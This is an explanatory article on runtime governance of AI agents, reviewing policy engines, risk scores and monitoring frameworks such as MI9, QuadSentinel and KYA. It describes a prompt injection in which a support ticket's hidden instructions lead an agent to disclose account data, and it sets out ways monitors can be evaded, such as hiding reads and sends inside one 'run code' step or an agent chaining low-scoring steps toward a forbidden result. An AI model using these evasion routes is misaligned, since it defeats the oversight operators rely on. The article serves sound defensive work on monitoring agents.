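# Runtime governance of AI agents: monitoring, recalibration and signals from several agents

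## What is runtime governance, and why is approval before deployment not enough?

Runtime governance is the practice of monitoring, evaluating and restricting an AI agent's actions while it works. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as database queries, web requests and emails, to complete a task. Organisations have traditionally approved software before release, based on tests and a review of its permissions. Runtime governance adds checks during operation, because an agent chooses much of what it does only after the task has begun. Most of the literature consists of preprints from 2025 and 2026, some of them by people who sell such checks.

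### One task, many paths

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks an agent to prepare a quarterly report. The agent reads a customer database, opens financial records, fetches competitors' data from the web, draws charts and emails the result. At each step, the language model receives the task, the history so far and the last tool's output, and it produces the next action rather than following a sequence written by a programmer. The agent's execution path is the ordered record of these steps, including each step's type, input and output.

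The path may differ when the company sets the same task again, because a language model's output varies from run to run. An early difference can affect later steps, since each step's result becomes part of the input to the next. One run might query the database once, and another five times because the first query failed. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. An agent that can run code may also write itself a new tool during a run, such as a function that sends mail without using the company's mail tool, though they add that most enterprise agents do not yet have unrestricted code execution.

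Variation matters partly because whether a step is safe can depend on the other steps the agent takes. The company may reasonably let the agent read customer records and send email, but a read followed by an email to an outside address may be a leak, and nobody can tell this from either step alone. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) give a banking example in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. One transfer of $4,800 is ordinary, but five in a row to the same destination look like an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. The problem can also be a missing step. Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), at the bank Barclays, describe in their governance framework *MI9* an agent that researches a market, consults a client, assesses the risk and executes a trade. Every action looks compliant, but the agent has skipped the independent approval that the firm's rules require between the analysis and the trade.

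### What the older controls can do

The simplest control is the prompt, the written instructions that go to the model with its task. A company can tell its agent never to email customer data without approval. This makes such emails less frequent, but the prompt can't block one that the model produces anyway. The model may misread the instruction, or an outsider may override it by planting text where the agent will read it, an attack known as prompt injection. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent whose job includes opening support tickets and answering queries. It opens a ticket with instructions hidden inside, follows them and discloses account data.

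Access permissions can block actions regardless of what an agent's prompt contains. An agent without a mail tool, for example, cannot send mail. In most implementations, though, the check depends only on which agent is asking and for what kind of action, so an agent allowed both to read and to send data can leak it. Marín and Chaudhary make this point about Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial product that evaluates each request against written rules with no memory of earlier requests. They propose adding their own history-based monitoring to such products, but have left its empirical evaluation to later work.

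Permission systems also predate agents. According to *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), companies built their identity and access systems over three decades for human users and fixed software services. An agent may exist for a single task and composes its actions as it goes. The paper also argues that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because alignment is a property of the model while authority depends on the deployment, so the matter can't be left to the model's developers.

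Content filters check the text of one message at a time. They can catch a social security number in an outgoing email, but not a paraphrase of a confidential deal, which contains no such pattern and breaks the rules only because the agent opened a restricted database some steps earlier. Developers also build checks into the agent's own code, but an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them, and the company cannot audit or update them separately from the agent.

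Tests before release let a company estimate how often an agent fails on the cases it tried, and block the release if the rate is too high. But tests can miss rare failures. If one run in 1,000 takes a harmful path, a test of 200 runs will miss the problem about 82 per cent of the time, and an agent that then runs 5,000 times a month will take that path about five times a month. More test runs make a miss less likely, but they don't help with changes after release. Marín and Chaudhary list model updates, shifts in prompts and adversarial manipulation as ways in which behaviour can change while the code stays the same. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says monitoring after deployment is crucial for AI systems in general because they are variable and unpredictable. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on three workshops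 and a literature review, records repeated calls for guidance on how to do this monitoring.

The remaining option is to have a person approve each consequential action. Kaptein and colleagues grant that a reviewer who sees the whole path can use judgement that no written rule captures, but they have practical doubts. A fleet of agents generates more requests than people can read carefully, a tired reviewer may simply click yes, and the path may already contain a violation by the time the request arrives. They would have rules require human approval only at chosen moments and show the reviewer the relevant history.

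An approval can also become invalid before the agent acts on it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) studies the interval between approval and execution, during which the facts, the policy or the approver's authority may change. The system it describes rechecks the grounds for an approval just before the action. In a replay of 42 scripted cases, it found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated, held 14 of the actions, and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often approvals become invalid in real workflows. Two of the four authors have addresses at runctrl.ai.

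### How far strict permissions go

A sceptic could answer that most of this trouble comes from giving agents too much. Security engineers have worked since the 1970s with the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets the minimum access that its task requires. Take the mail tool away from the reporting agent, let it save the report in a folder, and have an employee send it. The leak by email is then impossible, and nobody has to score behaviour or tune an alarm. (A web request can carry data out too, so the web tool would need similar treatment.)

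Advocates of runtime governance also rely on controls set before deployment. Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent that can run code freely might act outside the software that monitors it, and they call for limiting or isolating code execution in high-risk deployments. Three of their eight example rules need no monitoring during the task, because they depend only on registered facts about the agent, such as its documented purpose or permitted hours.

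Some requirements are also poorly suited to automatic enforcement. According to *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a rule belongs at runtime only if software can observe the relevant facts, the rule is precise enough to automate, and an intervention can happen before the action takes effect. "Do not email restricted records outside the company" might pass this test. "Present competitors fairly" would fail because it is too vague to automate, so a human reviewer should handle it. The paper calls such a requirement a misplaced runtime rule.

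For narrow tasks, the sceptic is probably right that removing risky permissions before deployment is enough. The argument is less convincing when a task needs two permissions that are dangerous together. An agent that answers customers by email from their records, for example, needs access to both the records and the mail tool. Schneider (2000) describes the general drawback of stricter policies in *Enforceable Security Policies*. A stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, but it may stop harmless runs too, and at the extreme it forbids everything. Splitting the job between two agents, one with the records and one with the mail tool, stops helping once the first passes its findings to the second.

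Rules based on an agent's history can also block harmless work. For example, a ban on outside email after any file read will block an agent that has read only a public price list. The founding papers do not establish how much harmless work each kind of restriction stops, which a company would want to know. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments (two of them work at Kyvvu, a firm that builds such a system), and Wang and colleagues tested MI9 only on synthetic records.

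### Observe, evaluate, intervene, adjust

Runtime governance is a repeating cycle for dealing with the risk that remains once an agent's permissions are as tight as its task allows. It begins with telemetry, the events that software records from a running agent, such as tool calls, messages and changes of plan. MI9's scheme covers planning events, such as setting a goal or reading from memory, as well as the agent's actions and its exchanges with people or other agents. Coverage depends on the toolkit developers used to build the agent, and some toolkits expose little beyond its actions. The rest of the cycle misses any events absent from the telemetry and any agents the company does not know it has.

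A policy engine is software that evaluates proposed actions against an organisation's rules and decides what happens next. An engine placed between an agent and its tools can stop a prohibited action, such as sending an email, before it happens. An engine that receives only logs, which may be all that an outside supplier of agents provides, can detect a violation but not prevent it.

Many rules need only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a manager has approved an action. Others use governance signals, which are measured quantities or events that can change how closely the organisation watches an agent or what the agent may do. Examples could include a read from a sensitive table or an unusual number of queries. To identify unusual behaviour, the engine compares current behaviour with a baseline, which is a record of normal behaviour. For the reporting agent, the baseline might be the tool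 calls from earlier reports. Drift is a change from that baseline over time, for instance if the agent reads more customer records each quarter to produce the same report. The engine can also combine signals into a dynamic score, a risk or trust value that it updates from the agent's behaviour as the agent runs.

When a score reaches a set threshold, the system intervenes by raising an alarm or restricting an action. In the scheme of Kaptein and colleagues, the engine can let the action pass, block it and end the task, or steer the agent by pausing it for human approval or adding a reminder to its context. Containment is the general term for restrictions placed on an agent after an alarm, from closer monitoring to isolation.

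A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Even when this rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones, and the monitor flags all the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Staff then face 110 alarms, of which 100 are false. Readers need to check which denominator each paper uses, because Wang and colleagues use the same term for false alarms as a share of all alarms. By their definition, the rate in this example would be 91 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

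The last part of the cycle is adjustment. Recalibration means changing a score or threshold so that its error rate again matches the chosen target. Kaptein and colleagues recommend testing a new rule before it may block anything, in a trial where the engine only logs what it would have flagged and staff compare the results with a representative sample of paths. Observation, evaluation and intervention can happen within a single step of a task. Adjustment is slower because it needs accumulated records and people to judge which alarms were right. Kaptein and colleagues write that there are not yet enough paths with such judgements attached for calibration.

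### Two older traditions

Rules about sequences come from runtime verification, a field of computer science that took its name from a workshop in 2001. Practitioners attach a monitor to a running program and compare the program's events with a formal specification. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu, early contributors at NASA's Ames Research Center, looked for errors in Java programs this way by analysing single runs. The method examines only the runs that occur, but it checks the actual program instead of a model of it. This trade-off suits agents, because nobody can list all the paths they might take.

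A year before the workshop, Schneider worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program when it is about to violate one. One of his example policies, which would also suit the reporting agent, forbids sending after a file read. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". A read moves it to the second, where it halts any attempt to send. It has to decide whether to halt without information about later steps. MI9's sequence rules are similar but add time limits, such as requiring a manager's approval within 60 seconds of a bank transfer.

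Alarms on measured quantities come from statistical process control in manufacturing, which NIST traces to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. He sketched a control chart in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. An engineer plots a measurement from the production line over time and draws a centre line at its average, with limits above and below. The limits are set so that almost all points fall between them while the process is stable. When a point falls outside, the engineer looks for a cause.

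NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that where to set the limits is a decision about risk. The usual limits are three standard deviations either side of the average. If the measurement follows a normal distribution, about 27 points in 10,000 fall outside them by chance, and management has to decide whether it can accept that many pointless searches for a cause. False alarms can be more common with small counts. In NIST's example, a count that averages 0.8 exceeds the upper limit by chance nine times in 1,000, against a nominal one in 1,000. Outside emails per task and failed logins are counts of this kind, so limits designed for manufacturing may raise far more false alarms than the nominal rate. Even when all points are inside the limits, something has probably changed if 25 in a row lie above the centre line and the next five lie below it.

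An agent's work changes by design, unlike the repeated job of a production line, so Wang and colleagues keep a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues. But the problem Shewhart faced still applies to agents. Around 1920 the Western Electric Company, which made Bell's telephones, had learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its departures from the average could make the output more variable, so its engineers needed a way to tell when to leave the machine alone.

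## How can a rule take account of what an agent has already done?

A rule can depend on an agent's past actions if the policy engine records each step and checks the record before allowing the next one. To enforce Schneider's ban on sending after a file read, the engine only needs to record whether a read has happened. Companies may also want rules that depend on how sensitive the data was, whether a manager has approved the action, or how long ago the manager approved it. Kaptein and colleagues propose a general mathematical form for such rules. MI9 expresses them as permitted sequences of events, and a system called QuadSentinel derives logical rules from a company's written policy.

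### A score for each proposed action

In their paper of March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues define a rule as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent and the facts the company has registered about it, such as its purpose, owner and risk class. P is the agent's execution path so far. The proposed action, s*, has a type and an input but no output yet. Σ is the shared governance state, where the policy engine keeps facts about all agents that no single agent's path contains. The result is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule.

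Five of the paper's eight example rules need information that accumulates during a task:

| Rule | Inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An agent may use personal data only after a step that checks for such data | Path, action | 0 or 1 |
| A high-risk agent needs human approval before an external action | Agent, path, action | 0 or 1 |
| An agent should not send sensitive data outside | Path, action, shared state | Highest sensitivity so far, divided by the top of the scale |
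| An agent may take only so many steps | Path | Steps taken, divided by the maximum |
| An agent that has seen one side of an information barrier may not access the other | All four | 0 or 1 |

Ordinary access permissions are a special case of this function that uses only the agent and the type of action and returns 0 or 1. Prompts don't qualify, because a prompt changes what the agent is likely to propose but doesn't evaluate any proposal.

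Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same score, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision from the log. They suggest a way to keep using one language model to judge another, a common practice that this requirement seems to rule out. The judging model's verdict becomes a step in the path, and a deterministic rule then checks it. An auditor can confirm that the engine acted correctly on the verdict, but not that the judging model would give the same verdict if run again.

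The framework is still an untested proposal. Its reference implementation is the engine of Kyvvu, the firm where two of the authors work.

### What the engine has to remember

Rereading the whole path before each step would be slow for an agent that takes thousands of steps. The engine can instead keep a state vector, a short list of values that it updates after each step. For the reporting agent, the list might contain the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps. Suppose the agent reads a public price list at level 0, reads a customer table at level 3 and draws a chart. The state vector is now "level 3, no approval, three steps". If the agent next proposes sending an outside email, the engine can apply the rules on approval, sensitive data and step count without rereading the earlier steps. According to Kaptein and colleagues, this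 kind of summary keeps everything their eight example rules need.

It does lose other information. For example, the entry "approved" doesn't record what the manager approved. In Kyvvu's engine, the standard approval rule accepts an approval from any earlier point in the task, so permission for one email could also cover a different email thirty steps later. A company that wants a fresh approval each time has to add a second rule requiring the approval to come immediately before the action.

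The engine also needs a definition of where a path begins and ends. Kyvvu keeps a separate history for each task and deletes it when the task finishes. If an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 in five separate tasks, each history contains only one transfer. A rule that checks only one task's history would miss the pattern, so the engine has another rule that counts an agent's recent steps of a given type across tasks. Long tasks can lose their histories before they finish, because the engine removes tasks older than an hour by default. A company whose agents work on tasks for longer would have to raise this limit.

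### Before or after the action

Only a check before an action can prevent a violation, so Kaptein and colleagues treat later checks as a fallback for companies that receive only logs. Later checks still provide material for audits and can help a company decide whether the agent may start another task.

A rule based on history needs some work both before and after an action. Kyvvu's engine evaluates the proposed action, the agent's software carries it out, and the engine then adds the result to the history. Some facts emerge only from the result. For example, the engine may not know whether a database query will return personal data until the query runs. The rule on sensitive data therefore labels the data after the read and blocks a later attempt to send it. This works if the read does no harm by itself. It would not prevent a command from deleting an important table if the only sign of the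 table's importance came from the error messages afterwards.

Spending limits have a similar gap. One of Kyvvu's rules adds up the cost of an agent's completed calls to a language model and blocks further calls once the total exceeds a budget. If the budget is $5 and the agent has spent $4.90, a call that costs $2 will still go through. The company could reduce the overshoot by estimating the cost of each call in advance, or by setting the limit below what it can afford.

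Both kinds of check work only if the engine receives steps small enough to judge. An agent might write a script that reads a customer table and posts it to a website. If the engine receives this as a single step called "run code", a ban on sending after a read will not apply, because neither a read nor a send appears in the path. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an isolated environment that reports each system call as a separate step, but they describe connecting that environment to the policy engine as an open engineering problem.

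Checking each step before it runs also adds a delay, though this should be small for simple rules. Kyvvu aims to evaluate ten rules against a history of 20 steps in under half a millisecond in 95 per cent of cases. That target is for the engine alone, excluding network time.

### Combining several rules

Several rules may apply to the same action, so the engine needs a way to combine their scores. Suppose the reporting agent has taken 40 steps out of a maximum of 200, and the most sensitive data it has read is at level 3 on a scale that ends at 5. It now proposes to email someone outside the company. The rule on sensitive data gives a score of 3/5, or 0.6, and the step limit gives 40/200, or 0.2. All the other rules give 0. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores with the formula

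v = 1 − Π(1 − π)

where Π means that the engine multiplies the terms for all the rules. In this case:

v = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

Each term 1 − π is the chance that the action complies with one rule. The product of these terms is the chance that it complies with every rule, but only if the violations are independent. If the two violations never occurred together, the chance of at least one would be 0.6 + 0.2, or 0.8. If the less likely violation occurred only together with the other, the chance would be 0.6. An agent's violations could plausibly be dependent, since a single planted instruction could both lengthen a path and cause a leak.

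The error can grow much larger with more rules. Twenty rules that each give a score of 0.05 combine to 0.64, but if they all respond to the same problem, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. A company could turn a mild concern into a likely block by writing the same rule in twenty slightly different ways. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores may block an action that no single rule would have blocked. They also acknowledge that companies with large sets of rules will need tools to find such cases, and that these tools do not exist yet.

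A more basic problem is that the scores in the example are not probabilities. An agent at step 40 has not exceeded a limit of 200 steps, so a 20 per cent chance of violation makes little sense. The 0.6 for sensitive data is a position on a scale, and nobody has shown that 60 per cent of such emails are violations. Kaptein and colleagues say that current scores indicate how serious a concern is and still need calibration against real violations.

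Kyvvu's current engine departs from the formula. Each rule returns only true or false, each violation has a severity, and by default the overall score is the highest severity among the violations. The engine allows the action if the score is 0, blocks it if the score is 1, and issues a warning for anything in between. Duplicate rules can't inflate this score, but five different moderate violations also score no higher than one, even though together they may be good evidence of trouble.

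### A risk budget for the fleet

Kaptein and colleagues also want companies to limit risk across all their agents. They give each completed task a usefulness value and a final violation score, which is the combined score at its last step. The engine should maximise the expected total usefulness of all tasks while keeping the expected sum of their final scores below a risk budget, B. The objective includes usefulness because an engine could otherwise meet any budget by blocking everything. A budget of 0.1 means the company tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks completing at any moment.

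Since the budget applies to a sum, the allowance for each task shrinks as the fleet grows. With 100 tasks and a budget of 0.1, the average final score can be at most 0.001. Under the step limit from the earlier example, a single harmless task that finishes after 20 of its 200 permitted steps has a final score of 0.1, which uses up the whole budget. Companies therefore can't use the budget as described until their scores behave like probabilities.

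Counting only the last step can also hide an earlier violation. Suppose the engine lets the outside email through despite its score of 0.68, and the agent then saves a log file and finishes. Saving the file sends nothing outside, so the rule on sensitive data returns 0. The final score is about 0.2, all of it from the step limit, and the company no longer counts the probable leak. The final score reflects an earlier violation only if the rule continues to give a high score afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the final score already reflects the whole path because every rule can use the path as an input, but their example rule on sensitive data does not keep its score high after a violation.

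One repair would be to store the highest score so far in the state vector and count that against the budget. Combining the scores from every step with the same formula would count the same doubt repeatedly. If one minor concern produced a score of 0.02 at each of 40 steps, the combined score would be 0.55. Blocked tasks need separate treatment because the paper gives them the score that led to the block, so a violation that the company's engine had prevented would still count against its budget.

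The framework also assumes that agents do not plan around the rules. An agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to take steps that each score low but together achieve a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues thought this unlikely for agents at the time of writing, but called the assumption fragile. They suggest that an engine could simulate the steps likely to follow a proposed action and score those too. It is unclear how the rules would stay deterministic, since the simulation would probably need a language model.

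### Sequences and deadlines

Many rules depend only on which events occurred and in what order, so they need no probabilities. MI9 applies such rules to the events in its telemetry, including planning events, which Wang and colleagues call cognitive events. In one of the paper's examples, an investment adviser agent reads from its memory and then sets a new goal. MI9 passes this pair of events to the policy engine, which checks it against the rules on changing goals.

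MI9 checks sequences with finite-state machines, which work like Schneider's two-state monitor but can have more states. For example, a rule might require a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds. A machine for this rule could start in an "idle" state. A transfer request moves it to "waiting" and starts a clock. If the manager approves in time, the machine moves to "approved". If 60 seconds pass without approval, it moves to "violated" and the system intervenes.

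This prevents an unapproved transfer only if the engine holds the transfer until the machine reaches "approved". If the bank sends the money immediately and expects the approval to follow, the machine can only report the violation a minute later. The bank also needs a separate machine for each transfer, with an identifier that links each approval to its request. Otherwise a manager who approves one of two pending transfers might unintentionally release both.

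The deadline also matters for a theoretical reason. Schneider showed that a monitor that works by halting a program can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some definite point. The rule "a manager must eventually approve" has no such point, because the approval could always come later. Adding "within 60 seconds" creates one. Kyvvu's engine includes an "eventually" type of rule, which requires a certain step to follow if some condition held earlier. Its documentation recommends checking requirements about a whole task when the task ends. This gives the rule a definite point of violation, but by then the agent has already taken every other step in the task.

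### How MI9 performed

Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios from industries such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated the governance logs. A separate instance of Flash judged the results by comparing the logs with the scenarios. MI9 detected 99.81 per cent of violations. The two baselines each combined Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, with a general tool for recording software events. The baseline with OpenTelemetry detected 93.98 per cent, and the one with LangSmith 68.52 per cent.

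The design of the test favoured MI9. The scenarios used MI9's own event format, and neither baseline used the cognitive events, where Wang and colleagues say most violations began. They also tuned MI9 to minimise the operator time and wrongly blocked actions expected from its interventions, within limits on delay, but left the baselines at their default settings. Language models both wrote and judged the cases, so some violations may have been easy for the judge to recognise but would be ambiguous in a real agent's records.

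The mix of attacks is also a poor match for rules about sequences. Of the 671 scenarios with an attack, 353 involved model inversion, data poisoning or evasion, which mainly target a model or its data and need not involve a forbidden order of actions. Only nine scenarios involved privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions it should not have.

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.0121 per cent for MI9, meaning the share of its alarms that were false, so a company can't use the figure to work out how often MI9 would interrupt harmless work. The rate is also surprisingly low. If Wang and colleagues averaged it over scenarios, as they did with their other measures, a single scenario in which every alarm was false would have raised it to about 0.1 per cent. Apparently no scenario was like that, even among the 362 without an attack. Either the harmless cases were very easy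 to recognise, or few scenarios were entirely free of violations.

MI9 prevented far fewer violations than it detected. It blocked 57.8 per cent of attempted violations, compared with 11.6 per cent and 2.0 per cent for the baselines, so it detected roughly two in five violations without stopping them. It gave a warning at least one event in advance for 67.2 per cent of violations. For a bank transfer or an outside email, the blocking and warning rates matter more than the detection rate.

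Risk.net, a finance trade publication, has also published a version of the MI9 paper by Wang and colleagues. There is still no evidence from agents in operation. Wang and colleagues write in the original paper that their synthetic evaluation needs to be followed by validation in live systems and by tests in which attackers target MI9 itself.

### From written policy to logic

*QuadSentinel* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do most of the work of turning a company's written policies into rules that software can check. This happens before the agents start work. For example, GPT-4o splits the policy "do not publish sensitive information" into two predicates (statements that can be true or false), "the information is sensitive" and "the action makes the information public". The rule then forbids any action for which both are true. The company can optionally have experts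 correct the translation before use.

Suppose an agent tries to publish an API key, a secret code that gives access to a software service. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the proposed action and marks both predicates as true. A logical check finds that the rule no longer holds and identifies the predicates responsible. The system can then block the action and tell the agent why, so the agent can remove the key and try again.

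The system's memory is the list of predicates that are currently true. At each step, the smaller model updates only the five predicates closest in meaning to the latest message or action, along with any that the tool's rules require. The others keep their earlier values. A value set at step 3, whether correct or mistaken, can therefore still affect a decision at step 30. The list doesn't record the order of events, so a rule that approval must precede a trade would need its own predicate for "approval already given", whereas a finite-state machine represents the order directly.

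In QuadSentinel, a language model called the referee can overrule the logical check. It receives the broken rules, the context and a threat level for the agent. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of information about dark net markets. The system wrongly marks the search as illegal activity because of its keywords, but the referee allows it because looking up a topic is not a crime. This avoids a false alarm, but an auditor would have to assess the referee's judgement as well as the logic. Kaptein and colleagues, by contrast, want deterministic rules.

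Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on two benchmarks built by other researchers. The first, ST-WebAgentBench, contains 256 office tasks on websites, and they manually evaluated a subset of these. QuadSentinel was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than ShieldAgent, an earlier system that also converts policies into logical rules. QuadSentinel also caught 10.1 points more of the unsafe cases, and its false-positive rate was 1.0 point lower.

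The second benchmark, AgentHarm, has 176 tasks based on 44 types of malicious behaviour, together with harmless versions. QuadSentinel blocked 85.2 per cent of the harmful cases and 2.3 per cent of the harmless ones, the latter being a false-positive rate in the usual sense. Yang and colleagues also counted a case as blocked when the agent's own language model refused the task, so the results measure the guard and the model together.

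Tests with parts of the system removed show how much its results depend on the referee. In the full version, GPT-4o-mini makes the first decision, and the stronger GPT-4o reviews any decision to block. With a single referee and no review, the system caught every harmful case but also blocked 34.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The review removed most of these false alarms, but the system then missed about one harmful case in seven. A company might reasonably prefer either version, depending on what its agents can do. The full version's false-positive rate of 2.3 per cent may also be somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of five results that the team obtained with different numbers of predicates, apparently on the same benchmark. The other settings gave rates between 4.5 and 9.1 per cent.

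These checks are far slower than a comparison with a state vector. On AgentHarm, the agents needed 10,699 seconds by themselves. QuadSentinel added 3,550 seconds, or about a third, and almost doubled the number of tokens, the units of text that language models process. ShieldAgent added 6,640 seconds.

Both people and models can make mistakes when they translate a policy into a rule. In Kyvvu's engine, a rule returns true when the action complies. Kyvvu warns that customers who want to block a dangerous combination of conditions often write a rule that requires all of them to hold, which permits the combination and blocks everything else. Kyvvu's own example of a combined rule appears to contain this error. The example is meant to require human approval before an agent that has read customer and product data sends a message, but by the documentation's explanation, it would allow the message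 without approval and block other actions.

Vague words in a rule cause errors even when the logic is right. One policy in the QuadSentinel paper forbids agents from deleting critical system files. In the example, the system marks a temporary log file as critical, and the referee has to overrule it. An expert later replaces "critical" with a test of which folder the file is in. This test is easier to check, but it protects only the folders the expert thought to list.

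A policy may also fail to cover the harmful behaviour. Yang and colleagues give the example of a compromised agent that creates thousands of empty files to exhaust a computer's resources. Creating a file breaks no rule, and the policy has no predicate for exhausting resources, so QuadSentinel allows every step. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated behaviour like this might eventually raise the agent's threat level and lead to a manual review.

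## How is an agent's risk scored while it runs?

An agent's risk score can have a static part, based on what the agent could do, and a dynamic part, based on what it has tried to do. The static part depends on factors such as the agent's abilities, permissions and human oversight, so it changes only when someone changes the agent or its setting. MI9 uses a static score to set how closely a company watches each agent. KYA, an open-source tool, adds a runtime score to a static one. Marín and Chaudhary's proposed system, RiskGate, compares evidence that an action is normal with an estimate of the risk that a check of that action alone would miss.

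### What an agent could do

MI9's static score is the Agency-Risk Index. An assessor gives the agent 0 to 3 points on each of twelve criteria, four each for autonomy, adaptability and continuity, which here means how much the agent retains from one session to the next. The reporting agent might score as follows:

| Dimension | Criterion | What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Multi-step planning | Makes plans of four or more steps with branches | 2 |
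| | Goal management | Adjusts details within a fixed goal | 1 |
| | Resource orchestration | Coordinates several tools in parallel | 2 |
| | Decision authority | Acts alone within limits and escalates exceptions | 2 |
| Adaptability | Strategy evolution | Tunes a single strategy | 1 |
| | Performance learning | Recognises simple patterns in its results | 1 |
| | Environmental responsiveness | Adjusts to changing conditions | 2 |
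| | Interaction adaptation | Varies its style slightly | 1 |
| Continuity | Memory architecture | Keeps selected memories permanently | 2 |
| | Operational continuity | Carries context between related interactions | 1 |
| | State complexity | Tracks its progress on the current task | 1 |
| | Knowledge integration | Retains standard procedures | 1 |

The dimension totals are 7, 5 and 5, each out of 12, and the index is their average:

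ARI = (7/12 + 5/12 + 5/12) / 3 = 17/36 ≈ 0.47

An agent with an index of up to 0.25 is in the first tier, "basic agency". The second tier, "semi-agentic", runs to 0.50, the third, "highly capable", runs to 0.75, and the fourth, "fully agentic", covers anything higher. The reporting agent is therefore in the second tier. If the company let it create and change its own goals, its score for goal management would rise from 1 to 3. Its index would then be 19/36, or 0.53, and it would move to the third tier, where MI9 activates more controls and monitors more often.

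Wang and colleagues weight the dimensions equally because they think each poses a different kind of risk. They argue that a highly autonomous agent that never adapts is dangerous in a different way from a highly adaptive one with no memory. But the index doesn't show which kind of risk an agent poses. Every dimension has four criteria on the same scale, so the formula reduces to total points divided by 36. An agent with 12 points for autonomy and none elsewhere scores 0.33, and so does an agent with 12 points for adaptability alone.

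The index also leaves out what the agent has access to, so an agent that books meeting rooms could have the same score as one that moves money. MI9 uses business impact separately, to determine the response to a violation, so a company that set monitoring by the index alone would miss this difference.

Access matters much more in *KYA* (Know Your Agents; Quadri, 2026), which describes a static score from 0 to 100 based on an agent's tools, data and oversight. Quadri works at Veldt Labs, which publishes the KYA software. Every agent starts with 5 points. The reporting agent might gain 4 for a tool that can change or send something, 10 for partial human oversight, 15 for handling personal data and 15 for running in a live system. If nothing else applied, its score would be 49. KYA labels scores below 30 low, 30 to 59 medium, 60 to 84 high, and 85 or more critical.

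KYA adds up the points for only some risk factors. For data, it counts only the most sensitive type, so an agent that reads both health records and personal data gets just the 30 points for health records. It does add up the points for powers over a computer, because an agent that can both run code (20 points) and use a command line (25 points) can do more damage than one that can do only one of these.

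KYA then multiplies the total when certain features occur together. For example, it multiplies an agent's score by 1.5 if the agent runs code and accepts input from users, since a user could plant instructions that the agent turns into code. Quadri tested the multipliers on six agent definitions. The multipliers raised one agent from 63 (high) to 94 (critical) and another from 57 (medium) to 68 (high), while the other four kept their labels. Multipliers can therefore change which agents a company reviews first, but the test included no incident data, so it could not establish whether the new labels were more accurate.

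### What an agent has tried to do

KYA's runtime score, which Quadri calls the rogue score, counts six kinds of event:

- a request for a tool that the user's role does not permit
- a request for a tool outside the agent's approved list
- an action that the policy engine blocks
- an attempt to reach another customer's data
- an output that contains a forbidden type of data
- a policy violation, such as a successful prompt injection

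Failed attempts count toward the risk score, because an agent that keeps asking for a forbidden tool may be compromised even if it never gets access. KYA also tracks weaker signs of trouble, such as unsupported or irrelevant answers, but gives them less weight because they cause more false alarms.

The score uses the events of the past 24 hours by default:

rogue score = min(50, Σ w × log₂(1 + c))

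Here c is the number of events of one kind, w is the weight for that kind, and Σ is the sum over all kinds. The logarithm reduces the effect of repeated events, so a very busy agent does not reach the maximum through volume alone. KYA adds this sum to the static score and caps the total at 100.

Suppose a company runs two copies of the reporting agent, each with a static score of 49. One sits idle while the other tries to call a privileged tool 50 times in an hour. The paper doesn't list the weights for this formula, but with a weight of 4, the attempts would add 4 × log₂(51), or about 23 points. The active copy's total would rise to 72, which is labeled high, while the idle copy would stay at 49, which is labeled medium. Another 50 attempts would add only about 4 points.

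Quadri says the formula treats varied misbehaviour as more suspicious than repeated misbehaviour. In the paper's example, one request for an unapproved tool plus one leak of personal data should score higher than ten requests for unapproved tools. But if a leak and a request have the same weight w, the pair scores 2w and the ten requests score about 3.5w. The pair scores higher only if a leak has at least about two and a half times the weight of a request.

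The caps can also keep the total from reflecting how an agent behaves. The runtime score can add at most 50 points, so an agent with a static score below 35 can never become critical. In Quadri's example of a bank, the agent that checks names against sanctions lists has a static score of 34. Even if it repeatedly leaked data, its total could reach only 84, which is rated high rather than critical. An agent with a static score of 100 has the same total whether it behaves well or badly. A company would need to look at the static and runtime scores separately to notice either problem.

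An event stops counting towards the runtime score after 24 hours, so an agent that made one forbidden request a day would have about the same score all year. KYA also keeps a separate trust score, which reflects older events, for agents, human users and automated accounts. This score starts at 50 and falls by 3 for a forbidden request (one outside the approved list), 10 for a data leak and 15 for an attempt to reach another customer's data. Trust recovers with time, but Quadri does not give the rate. If it recovered by 3 points a day, an agent that made one forbidden request a day would never lose trust overall.

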